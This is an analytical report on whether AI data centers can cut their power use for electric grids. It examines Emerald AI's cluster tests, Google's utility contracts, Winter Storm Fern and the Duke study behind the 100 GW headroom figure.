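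Emerald AI tried two rules for dividing the loss of speed among jobs. The "greedy" rule starts with the jobs that tolerate the most delay, to disturb as few jobs as possible. The "fair" rule slows all the flexible jobs in proportion to what each can tolerate, so a job allowed to lose 50% of its speed gives up five times as much as one allowed to lose 10%. Pausing jobs under the greedy rule affected the fewest jobs, while capping power under the fair rule kept the highest average speed. Combining capping and pausing under the fair rule gave the best compromise.

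Both rules rank jobs by what their owners will accept. An operator could also consider how much a power cap slows each job. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured this in 131 training runs on up to 32 Nvidia H200 chips, with caps between 200 W and the full 700 W. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost, then averaged the result over the caps tested. A job that loses 10% of its speed to save 20% of its power scores 2.

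All 25 job setups scored above 1, from 1.10 to 2.67, so on average each lost a smaller percentage of its speed than of its power. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had a median score of 1.27. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had medians of 1.43 in pre-training and 2.10 in fine-tuning. At those scores, a 25% power cut would slow training by about 20% for a dense model and about 12% for mixture-of-experts fine-tuning. Under a power cap, the H200 slows its arithmetic but keeps its memory running at almost full speed, so jobs that depend heavily on memory lose less speed.

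Measuring the score directly requires running a job at several power caps, which is impractical in normal operation, so Colangelo and colleagues estimated it from the chips' memory activity. The estimate was much less accurate for kinds of jobs left out of the fitting, explaining only about a quarter of the variation in their scores. In a simulated cluster with 30% less power, setting caps by this estimate still produced about 1,500 more tokens a second per job than treating all jobs alike. A perfect allocation would have produced about 2,400 more.

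### Phoenix: a 25% cut for three hours

The Phoenix cluster was part of a commercial Oracle data center. Emerald AI worked with the data and AI software company Databricks to design four mixes of training, fine-tuning and inference jobs. The largest job trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. Each job had a label that limited how far its average speed could fall over a period of three to six hours. The first four columns of figures show how many of the 256 GPUs ran under each limit, and the last shows how much computing the cluster would lose if every job slowed to its limit.

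| Mix of jobs | No slowdown | Up to 10% | Up to 25% | Up to 50% | Computing lost at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 48 | 0 | 48 | 160 | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% protected inference | 112 | 0 | 32 | 112 | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% flexible inference | 0 | 48 | 80 | 128 | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 32 | 0 | 64 | 160 | 38% |

The main events took place on 1 and 3 May 2025, during peak demand at two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project. The utilities wanted the cluster to reduce its power by 25% over 15 minutes, stay at that level for three hours, and then recover over another 15 minutes without rising above its earlier level. Conductor met these requirements on both days. On 1 May it used no power caps and only paused jobs or moved them to fewer GPUs, while on 3 May it combined caps with pauses.

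Another test re-enacted a California grid emergency from August 2020, with a 15% cut in power followed by another 10%. Emerald AI also reports 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours, with 212 jobs in total. The cluster met its power target every time, and no job slowed down more than allowed.

But the limits were generous. If the testers averaged speed over six hours, a job with the 50% label could stop for a three-hour event and still comply. Latitude Media described that label as allowing a job to take 50% longer, but a job at half speed takes twice as long. Emerald AI chose the jobs and labels in consultation with industry partners, so the result doesn't show how much slowdown paying customers would accept.

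The choice of jobs matters too. In the mix with the most protected inference, 112 of the 256 GPUs had to run at full speed. If all the GPUs draw the same power, cutting the cluster's power by 25% requires a cut of about 44% on the other 144. Even this mix had much more interruptible work than the Alibaba fleet that Li studied, where stopping every low-priority job would have freed only 12% of the power used to run jobs on GPUs.

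Emerald AI measured the cut using the GPUs' own power readings, which exclude the rest of the site's power use. If 35% of a site's power can't be reduced, as Liang assumed, a 25% cut in GPU power lowers the site's draw by only about 16%. Emerald AI's June 2026 slides list a 40% reduction for Phoenix, but the paper reports a sustained cut of 25%.

### London: cuts without warning

Conductor had less information in London, where it did not know which jobs would come next. In December 2025, it controlled 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs for five days at a new data center belonging to Nebius, a cloud computing company. A scheduler picked jobs at random and started a new one whenever GPUs became free, so in most experiments jobs started and finished several times an hour.

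*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) lists only fine-tuning jobs in London, on openly available models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) also lists batch inference. Neither paper includes interactive inference among the London jobs.

National Grid and EPRI submitted 22 requests through an online portal without telling Emerald AI what was coming. The requests contained more than 200 targets for power levels and for how fast power should change, and the cluster met them all. Several of the requests re-enacted real events on the British grid.

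One request was based on the surge in demand during England's Euro 2020 football match against Germany, when viewers switched on kettles at the breaks. The cluster cut its power by 35% for half an hour around halftime and by 25% for an hour at the end.

Another test recreated the events of 9 August 2019, when Britain lost 1.38 GW of generation within seconds and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The cluster, given no notice, cut its power use by about 30% in 40 seconds. In a separate surprise test, it cut power use by 40% in about a minute. Published timings vary slightly. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* gives 30 seconds for the smaller cut, and Emerald AI's slides give just under 80 seconds for the larger.

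Williams and colleagues reasonably compare these speeds with those of some reserves and emergency demand response programs. The joint report's comparison with industrial batteries is too generous, because a battery can respond in about a second.

Other requests were for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting between two and ten hours. On one day, National Grid and EPRI sent four requests within about ten hours, two for immediate cuts and two for cuts lasting hours. The cluster also followed a signal that tracked the carbon emissions of British electricity and changed every five minutes. According to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, this reduced emissions from the cluster's electricity by more than 10% during the test.

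The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed in the ten-hour test. That test cut power by only 10%, so the figure doesn't show how much a 40% cut would slow them. Low-priority jobs accounted for most of the lost performance. Conductor slowed some of them during the football event, and in the long events it delayed lower-priority work until off-peak hours.

Protecting some jobs makes the cut much deeper for the others. If protected jobs use half of a cluster's power, cutting the cluster's total by 40% means cutting the other jobs' power by 80%. GPUs still draw some power when idle, so the operator would have to pause nearly all of those jobs.

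The London power figures cover more equipment than those from Phoenix. Emerald AI estimated the power of whole racks, including ordinary processors, networking and storage, and checked the estimates against Nebius's rack meters. But the test was less like everyday operation than Williams and colleagues' phrase "production conditions" suggests. EPRI describes it as small-scale and says Nebius had taken the cluster out of production for it, so no customer was waiting for the jobs to finish.

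### Moving inference from Virginia to Illinois

Interactive inference is harder to delay, so Emerald AI tested moving some of it to another site. Oracle provided a 60 kW cluster with 80 H100 chips in Ashburn, Virginia, and an identical one in Chicago. Both ran the same 32-billion-parameter model. Williams and colleagues report that 10% of "live inference traffic" moved between the sites, but a benchmarking tool, rather than real users, generated the requests.

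During a winter peak on the network of Dominion Energy, which serves Ashburn, the testers limited every GPU at the Ashburn site to 375 W, a little over half of an H100's 700 W rating. They lowered the power over 15 minutes and held the cap for three hours. A load balancer, the program that decides which site receives each request, tracked how long each site took to answer and sent more requests to Chicago as Ashburn slowed down.

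In Ashburn, the average wait for the first token rose by about 30 milliseconds and stayed at that level throughout the event. This increase is more than a third of the 80 milliseconds that Ma and colleagues allow for a first token. A person using a chatbot would hardly notice it, though a few requests may have waited much longer than the average. In Chicago, waits rose only briefly, until the site's software brought more GPUs into service. Utility Dive overlooked the small but lasting delay in Ashburn when it described the move as having no loss of service quality.

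The method works only if the receiving site has spare GPUs. Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kW, or about 5% of the cluster's 60 kW, when it took a tenth of Ashburn's traffic. If Ashburn had shut down completely, Chicago would have had to take about ten times as many requests. A company that keeps GPUs idle for such events pays for chips it rarely uses.

The move also helps with only some grid shortages. PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to northern Illinois, serves both Ashburn and Chicago. If that whole region is short of generation, Chicago's extra 3.1 kW cancels part of the saving in Ashburn.

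### Oregon and the other demonstrations

The Oregon test most closely resembled the long events a heat wave can cause. Portland General Electric sent instructions to a cluster in Hillsboro. According to a March 2026 press release from Emerald AI, the cluster cut its power by 20% in a freezing-rain scenario and by more than 25% for at least six hours on three consecutive days in a re-enactment of the June 2021 heat dome. It also sustained a response through a 24-hour emergency and reduced its load in response to California electricity prices.

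The press release describes control by software and mentions no batteries or generators. The test is evidence that a cluster can keep its power use down for a long time, but the effect on users is unclear because the release gives no figures for how many jobs were flexible or how much any of them slowed. Isaac Barrow, who manages Portland General Electric's data center business, told Utility Dive that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will cut back lucrative work.

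Emerald AI's slides list another completed test, on 80 H100 chips in Chicago, with "shielded / unknown workloads". The label suggests that Conductor had no information about what the jobs were. Success would be valuable to cloud companies, which often can't inspect their customers' jobs, but the slides give no measurements from this test.

That makes five demonstrations. Sivaram counted six in September 2026 but did not identify the sixth. It may be a pilot with Nvidia and Silicon Valley Power, the municipal utility in Santa Clara, California. The pilot had no results yet when the City of Santa Clara announced it. In the first phase, the utility can see an Nvidia data center's demand in real time and send the data center requests based on simulated events. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field, describes the pilot as dealing more with how the utility monitors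 this demand than with how to reduce it.

### Frontier runs and busy services

Conductor works best on a cluster with many different jobs, because the operator can usually delay some of them. At a site devoted to one frontier training run, the operator has to slow or pause the whole job.

None of these tests cut power to a frontier training run. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 GPUs, and London had 96 in total, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. In Phoenix, the number of GPUs in a job made little difference to how much a power cap slowed it, which gives some reason to expect similar behavior in larger jobs. If the median score of 1.27 for dense models also held for a frontier run, cutting GPU power by 25% for three hours would lose about 35 minutes of progress. This estimate extrapolates from tens of GPUs to many thousands, and it leaves out the risk of a failed restart if the operator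 pauses the job instead.

The London test may also have been an easier case because it relied on fine-tuning. In Phoenix, pre-training lost more speed than fine-tuning or inference at moderate power caps. A site that mainly pre-trains models would probably lose more speed for the same reduction in power.

The evidence on busy interactive services is weaker still. In Phoenix, Conductor did not curtail real-time inference, and according to the paper, customers with strict latency or reliability requirements may refuse any throttling at a single site. The Virginia test did slow interactive inference, but spare GPUs in Chicago could take over some of the work.

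*PowerSlider* (2026) uses a simulator to study language models serving requests under power cuts of up to 60%. In a check against a real cluster of eight GPUs, the simulator came within 4% of the measured rate of requests answered on time and within 9% of the measured time within which 90% of requests finished. When long reasoning requests saturate the cluster, slowing the chips can't achieve the deeper cuts, so the system has to consolidate its work on fewer GPUs when it has no spare capacity.

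### Scale, reliability and independence

A 100 MW data center is about 770 times the size of the London cluster. In National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, Sivaram said the same approach could be applied to much larger sites. But according to the joint London report, operators will have to coordinate cooling and airflow with the power use of thousands of GPUs. The nearly 100 MW site in Virginia is meant to test this.

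Total power should be easier to predict at a larger site, because starts and finishes average out more smoothly among thousands of jobs than among dozens. But cutting power as fast as the London test did could cause problems at that scale. A 40% cut in one minute at a 100 MW site is a change of 40 MW per minute, four times the limit that Alberta's grid operator may set for large data centers.

The 200 targets in London, all met, came from only 22 requests to one cluster. Together with the 33 experiments in Phoenix, that makes 55 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, a system that fails one time in ten would have only a 0.3% chance of passing all 55, so the results are good evidence against a failure rate that high. A system that fails one time in 50 would have about a one-in-three chance. A utility that relies on these power cuts instead of building a new line may need a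 failure rate lower than one in 50.

Most of the people reporting these results have a stake in them. Emerald AI employed 10 of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors and 13 of the 18 on the London and Virginia paper. The others came from Nvidia, Oracle, EPRI and the utilities involved. By June 2026, Emerald AI's slides also listed the president of Salt River Project as an adviser and Databricks' chief AI scientist as an investor. Salt River Project had helped set the Phoenix targets, and Databricks had helped design the jobs.

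Outside checks make the power results fairly credible. *Nature Energy* published a peer-reviewed version of the Phoenix paper in 2026. In London, National Grid and EPRI chose the size and timing of the cuts, and Nebius supplied meter readings, as Oracle did for the Virginia test. The job performance results depend more on Emerald AI, which measured speed in Phoenix with its own scripts and helped choose what counted as acceptable.

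An independent replication would send similar requests to a cluster whose jobs Emerald AI and its partners had not selected. The published work on other controllers uses far less hardware. *Coordinating GPU Data Centers and Power Grid Regulation Service* (2026) tested a single server with eight GPUs. The server's power followed signals that PJM uses to balance supply and demand, while it ran an image-recognition service alongside more flexible training work. The paper then estimated the effect of a 100 MW data center by multiplying the result by the number of such servers the data center could power. This doesn't test whether thousands of servers with different jobs could respond together.

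## Contracts and sites in operation

Google has gone furthest beyond trials. By March 2026 it had agreed with American utilities to make 1 GW of demand response available. A contract like this sets the largest cut a utility can request, but the utility may request less or nothing at all, and the site may deliver less than it promised.

| Arrangement | Size agreed or planned | Use so far | Source of the relief |
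|---|---|---|---|
| Google's contracts with five utilities | 1 GW | No reported event | Computing |
| Google in Omaha, Nebraska | Not published | Three grid events in 2024 | Computing |
| Google in Oklahoma | Not published | One storm in January 2026 | Computing |
| Google's agreement with Voltus | Up to 100 MW | No reported event | Other customers' batteries and thermostats |
| Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia | 96 MW site | No reported event | Computing, possibly with batteries and generators |
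| Silicon Valley Power pilot | Site of several megawatts | Simulated events | Computing |

The announcements and press reports on these arrangements don't give a measured cut in megawatts for any of them.

### Google's 1 GW of contracts

Google announced the first two contracts in August 2025 in *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. They are with Indiana Michigan Power, for a new data center in Fort Wayne, and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, announced the 1 GW total in March 2026. His *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (2026) lists three more utilities: Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy.

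Google built the underlying technology to reduce its emissions. Its "carbon-intelligent computing platform", introduced in 2020, assigned energy-intensive tasks to data centers when their local grids had plenty of renewable power (Wittenberg, 2026, *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*). Google then used the same ability to help grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan by shifting non-urgent work, such as processing a YouTube video. In 2024, a US Energy Department report found no other company in the country running its data centers this way, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

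Cutting power use in a grid emergency is harder than shifting work to lower carbon emissions, because a utility that expects a cut on the coldest morning of the year needs it that morning. When the goal is lower emissions, failing to move a task to a windy night raises them only slightly, and the software can try again the next night.

The recent contracts cover machine learning, which includes both training and inference. Terrell says Google can "limit or shift a portion" of this work, but doesn't say which portion. According to Bisnow, machine learning is a good candidate because it uses a great deal of power, operators can easily separate it from other computing, and it is less critical than traditional cloud services. Google said in its August post that Search, Maps and cloud customers in industries such as healthcare need high reliability, which limits how flexible a data center can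 be. Since Search now uses AI models to write some of its answers, Google probably has to protect part of its machine learning from these reductions too.

Google may also be unable to deliver the full 1 GW today. If changes to computing can cut a site's power by 25%, as they did in Phoenix, Google would need 4 GW of data centers on the five utilities' grids to free 1 GW. Wittenberg describes the commitment as "up to" 1 GW, and Terrell says the three newer contracts use demand response to help new data centers connect sooner. Sites that are still under construction or only partly filled with chips have little demand to cut.

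Google's total load is growing so quickly that 1 GW is difficult to express as a share of it. Wittenberg reports that electricity consumption at Google's data centers rose 27% in 2024. Two more years at that rate would add 61%, so a share based on 2024 consumption would be much too high for 2026.

### How the contracts could reduce grid capacity

Indiana Michigan Power and Google intend to count Google's flexible demand in the utility's overall supply plan, according to Enlit World's *Google inks demand response deal with Midwest US utility*. If the utility can rely on Google to cut 100 MW at the peak, it can build or buy roughly 100 MW less generation capacity.

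Terrell describes demand response only as a way to bridge the gap while utilities build new generation and storage, which takes longer. On his account, the contracts postpone some construction but may not permanently replace it. Google is also bringing solar, geothermal and long-duration storage projects to these grids, so if one of its data centers connects early, those projects may be part of the reason.

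Tom Wilson, a technical executive at EPRI, told Wittenberg that the real incentive for large technology companies is getting connected "months to years faster".

### Google's cuts during grid events

Google has publicized two cases in which it cut machine learning or other computing for a US utility. In Omaha, it reduced the power used by machine learning during three grid events in 2024. Latitude Media's *Google expands demand response to target machine learning workloads* describes all three as emergencies. One came in January, when a winter storm knocked power plants offline, according to ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids*. In Oklahoma, Google reduced demand at a data center in January 2026 at the request of the Grand River Dam Authority, a public utility.

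These cases are good evidence that Google can cut its computing when a real utility needs it to, which Emerald AI's tests on selected jobs could not show. But neither utility is among the five that Terrell names, so the cases don't show how the 1 GW of contracts performs. Google's August post also omits how large the Omaha cuts were, how long they lasted, and how much they delayed the jobs.

Google won't disclose the exact terms of its agreements either. Terrell told Wittenberg that each one is different and depends on the data center, the utility and its power plants. The utilities involved have their own meters and may know how well Google performed, but a planner at another utility can't use that experience to decide how much of a promised cut to count on.

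### Paying other customers to cut demand

Google also pays for flexibility that involves no AI work. It has a three-year agreement with Voltus, one of the alliance's launch partners, for up to 100 MW of capacity in PJM's region. According to Google's *We’ve signed a first-of-its-kind agreement with Voltus*, Voltus will use equipment such as batteries and smart thermostats to reduce demand when the grid needs it, and will pay the homes and businesses that take part.

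This can free generation capacity because power plants must meet everyone's combined demand. Suppose a region has no generation to spare at its peak, and a new data center wants 100 MW. If 100,000 homes each reduce their air conditioning by 1 kW during the peak hours, the region's peak stays the same. The data center can run every GPU at full speed throughout, while the households accept slightly warmer rooms in return for a payment.

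The exchange adds capacity only if the households' cuts are new, so paying for a thermostat that another program already adjusts at the peak doesn't help. Cuts at distant homes may not relieve an overloaded line next to the data center. Air conditioners also tend to run harder after an event to cool the rooms again, so Voltus would have to stagger their return if the grid were still under strain.

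A company with expensive chips may well lose less money by paying households than by slowing its own computing. The agreement is therefore a plausible way to serve more data centers with the same power plants, but Google could fulfill it without delaying any training jobs.

### The flexible data center in Manassas

The first large site built around Emerald AI's software is in Manassas, Virginia. Nvidia, Emerald AI, EPRI, PJM and the data center developer Digital Realty presented it on 29 October 2025 as the 96 MW Aurora AI Factory, according to S&P Global (2025). Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) reported that Digital Realty was already building the facility, which covers about 815,000 square feet. Nvidia now calls it the AI Factory Research Center and plans to fill it with Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI hardware.

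The partners want other developers to be able to copy the site, so they are building it to a reference design (a detailed template) and a new certification standard for flexible power. Nvidia's DSX Flex software connects the data center to grid services.

Latitude Media's *How the world's first flexible AI factory will work in tandem* describes the aim as "connect and manage", meaning a site connects before the utility finishes upgrading its power lines and cuts its demand when necessary. If it can reliably cut its demand by 25%, the 96 MW site could connect to lines with room for only 72 MW in the worst hours.

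The partners first planned to open the site in the first half of 2026, but the opening has slipped. In March, NVIDIA said it expected to deploy the flexibility software there "later this year", and Sivaram still gave late 2026 in a September column. A news summary that NVIDIA published on 1 December covers its work on grid flexibility but does not mention an opening. By early December there was no public confirmation that the site was running, and it has not yet provided any operating results.

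When results come, they may combine cuts in computing power with power from other equipment. Sivaram said in *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass* (Blum, 2026) that Emerald AI can also draw on a data center's battery or backup generator. To tell how much of a reduction came from computing, outsiders would need the chips' power readings and the speed of the jobs.

How far results from Nvidia's research center in Manassas apply elsewhere would also depend on whose jobs were running there. If Nvidia uses the center mainly for its own work, it can decide which projects to delay. A cloud company would need its customers to agree, so success at Manassas would be only partial evidence that one could do the same.

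### Silicon Valley Power's pilot

In Santa Clara, California, finished data centers are standing empty for lack of power. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown sit idle* describes two, one owned by Digital Realty and the other by Stack Infrastructure. Each can hold 48 MW of computing equipment, and neither had a firm date for receiving full power. Data centers consume 60% of the electricity that Silicon Valley Power sells, according to The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*.

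In an emergency, such as the failure of a transmission line, the utility can currently reduce demand only by disconnecting an entire feeder, a circuit that may supply three or four data centers. Its director, Nico Procos, called this "a blunt instrument" and said it could cut off 200 MW when the utility needed to cut only 50 MW. In many cases an employee also has to drive to the substation and coordinate with the customers.

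Under the pilot, the operators can instead ask a multi-megawatt Nvidia data center for exactly the power reduction they need, though the first phase uses simulated events. Emerald AI has no direct connection to the utility's equipment. The City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026) says Emerald AI will work with major utility customers, and that the findings will help the utility plan "phased energization", in which a new data center receives its power in stages.

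The pilot is far smaller than the utility would need. Procos gave the example of a hot July day on which the utility loses a power plant and needs 100 MW of relief. If each data center could cut its demand by 25%, data centers totaling 400 MW would have to take part. The two empty buildings would need 72 MW at the peak, excluding cooling, even if both made the same cut. If the grid had no power to spare, existing data centers totaling 288 MW would have to cut 25% to free that much.

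Sivaram told the newspaper that data centers willing to be flexible could receive capacity that the utility can't otherwise offer. Procos doesn't expect the software to change the utility's long-term construction plans, but he thinks it could help the utility meet existing commitments until new equipment is ready.

The Silicon Valley Voice reported on the project more than six months after it began. The only test result in that report is the 25% cut in Phoenix, so there is no evidence yet from Santa Clara.

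### What data centers did in Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern, which hit much of the United States in late January 2026, put data centers under the kind of strain these arrangements are meant to relieve. On 24 January, the US Energy Department declared a power emergency in Texas and authorized the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to deploy backup generation at data centers and other large facilities, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Declares Power Emergency in Texas as Storm Boosts Demand* (2026).

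Backup generators are attractive in an emergency because they can take a site's whole demand off the grid, whereas reducing computing load in Phoenix cut demand by 25%.

But Texas didn't need the generators. ERCOT (2026) reported that the grid remained stable from 23 to 26 January, with enough generation and reserves throughout. The state never reached the alert level at which the order would have applied to the generators, according to Joshua Rhodes, a research scientist at the University of Texas at Austin quoted by TechYes. Experts also said it was unclear how using them would work in practice, or how much authority the federal government had. Rhodes argued that officials should settle these questions well before a storm.

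ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said that some data centers and cryptocurrency miners in Texas had voluntarily cut their demand during a storm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). In its *Post-Event Report* (2026), ERCOT mentions working with both groups to keep them aware of grid conditions. Neither account separates AI data centers from the rest or specifies whether the sites slowed their computing or switched to generators.

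A cryptocurrency miner can stop its machines at almost any moment and lose only the income from the hours they are off. Unlike an AI data center, it has no customers waiting for answers and no months-long training run to restart.

Demand figures don't show how much the large sites lowered peak demand. In an analysis published by KeyFacts Energy, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that peak demand in both ERCOT and PJM was about 10 GW lower than expected. It said cuts by large customers might explain part of the gap but called the evidence mixed. Ten data centers that each cut 100 MW would account for only a tenth of a 10 GW gap, so their response would be hard to distinguish from forecast error.

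Wood Mackenzie's own sensors showed that as prices soared during the storm, some cryptocurrency sites reduced their consumption throughout, while some data centers in Virginia kept drawing steady power. The Virginia operators may have had fixed-price contracts that shielded them, or they may have valued their computing more than the savings from using less power.

Many data centers' agreements with utilities and local governments are not public, as Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) points out. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a site that kept running at full power broke a promise to cut back or never made one.

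Wittenberg reports that Google shifted workloads at its Oklahoma data center during the storm, which makes the site the clearest case of grid relief from computing. But the wider region was not short of power. Its grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool, exported electricity to the east throughout the storm, peaking at about 3,500 MW, according to Advanced Power Alliance's *Wind Output Enabled SPP Exports to Neighbors During Winter Storm Fern* (2026). The Grand River Dam Authority may have needed help with its own supply, its costs or a local line. Which of these it needed would determine what kind of grid capacity Google's cut could replace.

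## The calculation behind the 100 gigawatt figure

Sivaram's claim that the United States could fit 100 GW of moderately flexible AI data centers on its existing grid goes back to a February 2025 Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth*, by Norris, Profeta and colleagues. They estimated how much new demand American power systems could serve if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its past peak. They found room, which they call headroom, for 98 GW if those customers gave up 0.5% of the electricity they could use in a year, and for 126 GW if they gave up 1%.

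The study calculated its figure from records of past demand and did not test any data centers. It counts any reduction in grid power, whether a site slows its computing, moves work elsewhere or starts a generator. It can therefore indicate how much new demand the grid might have room for if that demand is flexible, but not whether AI work can supply the flexibility.

### Data and method

The study covers 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match electricity supply and demand in each region. They range from PJM down to single utilities such as Portland General Electric, and together they serve 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. For each one, Norris and colleagues took EIA's hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 and corrected gaps and obvious errors.

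They then set a summer ceiling and a winter ceiling, each equal to the highest demand in that season over those nine years. The summer ceiling also applied in April, May, September and October, and the winter one in March and November. They reasoned that a region that once served 100 GW should be able to do so again.

New data centers enter the calculation as a constant load that draws the same power in every hour. If D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new load and P is the ceiling, the new load must cut:

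max(0, D + L − P)

When everything fits under the ceiling, the cut is zero. Otherwise the new customers cut the excess. Adding up the cuts over a year gives the curtailed energy, and dividing that by what the new load would use at full power all year gives the curtailment rate:

curtailment rate = Σ max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

The calculation adjusts L until the rate, averaged over the nine years, equals a chosen limit. That value of L is the region's headroom, and the national figure is the sum of the headroom in all 22 regions.

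### A small yearly rate can require a total cut

Suppose a region has a ceiling of 100 GW and developers add 10 GW of data centers. The new sites have to cut whenever existing demand exceeds 90 GW. If that happens in 100 hours of the year, by 4 GW on average, they give up 400 GWh out of a possible 87,600 GWh. Their curtailment rate is 0.46%, close to the rate behind the 98 GW result. The depth of the cut varies greatly from hour to hour:

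| Existing demand | Demand with the new sites at full power | Required cut | Depth of curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 GW | 99 GW | 0 GW | 0% |
| 92 GW | 102 GW | 2 GW | 20% |
| 94 GW | 104 GW | 4 GW | 40% |
| 97 GW | 107 GW | 7 GW | 70% |
| 100 GW | 110 GW | 10 GW | 100% |

In the last row, existing customers use everything up to the ceiling, so the data centers have to stop drawing grid power altogether. That hour adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the yearly rate, but it determines how much backup equipment the sites need in order to keep computing.

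The Duke method always produces an hour with no room for new load, because each ceiling is the region's record demand from the nine years, and existing demand alone reaches it in that hour. In a milder year, when existing demand peaks at 97 GW, the deepest cut in the example is 7 GW, but the utility can't know in advance whether a year will be mild.

### The results: 76, 98 and 126 GW

Norris and colleagues report for how many hours the new load would have to cut back and how much of it could keep running. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of hours with deep cuts. All the hour figures are averages across the regions.

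| Curtailment rate | Headroom | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut over 25% | Hours with a cut over 50% | Average length of an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 35 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 71 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 142 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 721 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

Doubling the curtailment rate from 0.5% to 1% raises headroom by only 29%, because a larger new load pushes demand above the ceiling in more hours of the year.

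Five regions account for about 60 of the 98 GW. PJM has 18 GW, the central grid operator MISO 15 GW, ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool about 10 GW each, and Southern Company 8 GW. The full 98 GW is available only if developers spread their data centers across regions in roughly these proportions.

Regions tend to have more headroom when demand in their busiest season has a few sharp peaks and is much lower the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues measured this pattern with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It explained 86% of the differences in headroom between regions at a 5% curtailment rate but only 48% at 0.5%. At the lower rate, headroom depends more on a few extreme hours, which are also the hardest to forecast.

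The season of the cuts varies too. At the 1% rate, 92% of curtailment at Arizona Public Service would fall in summer, while 92% in the area run by California's grid operator would fall in winter. California's demand is highest in hot weather, but its cuts would come mostly in winter because the winter ceiling is the winter record, which is far below what the same grid serves in summer. This ceiling probably understates California's winter headroom, although solar farms produce less in winter and some plants will be out for maintenance.

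Norris and colleagues say the number of hours is comparable to that of existing demand response programs. They cite programs at two California utilities that can interrupt customers for up to 180 hours a year. The 98 GW result just fits within that limit, but the 126 GW result requires about twice as many hours. Both results also involve more power than American demand response programs had registered in 2023, which was at most 64 GW. Even the smaller result requires customers who can, at worst, cut all 98 GW.

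### Nvidia's summary of the study

NVIDIA attributes the 100 GW figure to the Duke study. According to its post about Emerald AI, new AI data centers could free up that much capacity if they cut their power use "by just 25% for two hours at a time", for less than 200 hours a year.

In the 98 GW result, the new load reduces its power use for an average of 177 hours a year, in events that last 2.1 hours on average. The curtailment rate is 0.5%, so the energy cut each year equals 43.8 hours of use at full power. Spread over 177 hours, that is an average cut of about 25%.

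But a data center would sometimes have to do more than the averages in the summary suggest. In 71 of the 177 hours the required cut is deeper than 25%, and in 22 it is deeper than 50%. The average event lasts two hours, but Norris and colleagues counted every hour with any cut at all, so many brief, shallow events can pull the average down even if a heat wave requires a much longer cut.

### What cuts of 25% to 40% could deliver

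In Phoenix and London, changes to computing alone cut a cluster's power by 25% to 40%. If every new data center could do this whenever asked, for as long as necessary, cuts of up to 25% could deliver about two thirds of the curtailed energy behind the Duke study's 98 GW result, and cuts of up to 40% could deliver almost nine tenths. This calculation assumes that the depths of the required cuts are spread evenly within the study's published bands.

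The shortfall comes in the hours when the grid has the least spare capacity. When demand in each region is at its record, 98 GW of data centers would still draw about 74 GW with 25% cuts, or about 59 GW with 40% cuts. Pausing every job would reduce that draw but not eliminate it, because idle GPUs still use power. Batteries, generators or cuts by other customers would have to cover the rest. Without them, partial cuts let the grid serve more data centers only if it has spare capacity at the peak, and the Duke method assumes it has none.

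The energy think tank Ember is more pessimistic about computing, reporting in *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* that only 3% of global data center capacity could shift its power demand and that on-site generation and storage offer greater potential. Many of those data centers do no AI work, so a new American site full of training jobs could do much better. Even so, in the hours with the deepest cuts, most of the 98 GW would have to come from other equipment or from shutting sites down.

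### Power lines, plant outages and other limits

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and describe its limits. The most important limit is that they did not model power lines. Their method adds up demand across a whole region, so it treats a data center beside a large power plant the same as one at the end of an overloaded line.

The formula also doesn't account for power plant outages. It sets the ceiling from past demand, so the ceiling stays the same however many plants are out of service. Suppose existing demand in the example region is 88 GW on an April afternoon. Adding 10 GW brings the total to 98 GW, still under the ceiling, so the formula requires no cut. But if maintenance and breakdowns have reduced the available supply to 95 GW, the region is 3 GW short. Using the summer ceiling in spring and autumn worsens this problem, because owners schedule much of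 their maintenance for those months.

Planners normally account for outages by estimating the risk of a supply shortfall in each hour. Norris and colleagues used peak demand as a substitute for that estimate. They acknowledge that this substitute is becoming less reliable as grids add wind and solar power. The riskiest hour may now come after sunset, when demand has fallen a little but solar output has disappeared. In that case, data centers that cut their power use only at peak demand would return to full power too early.

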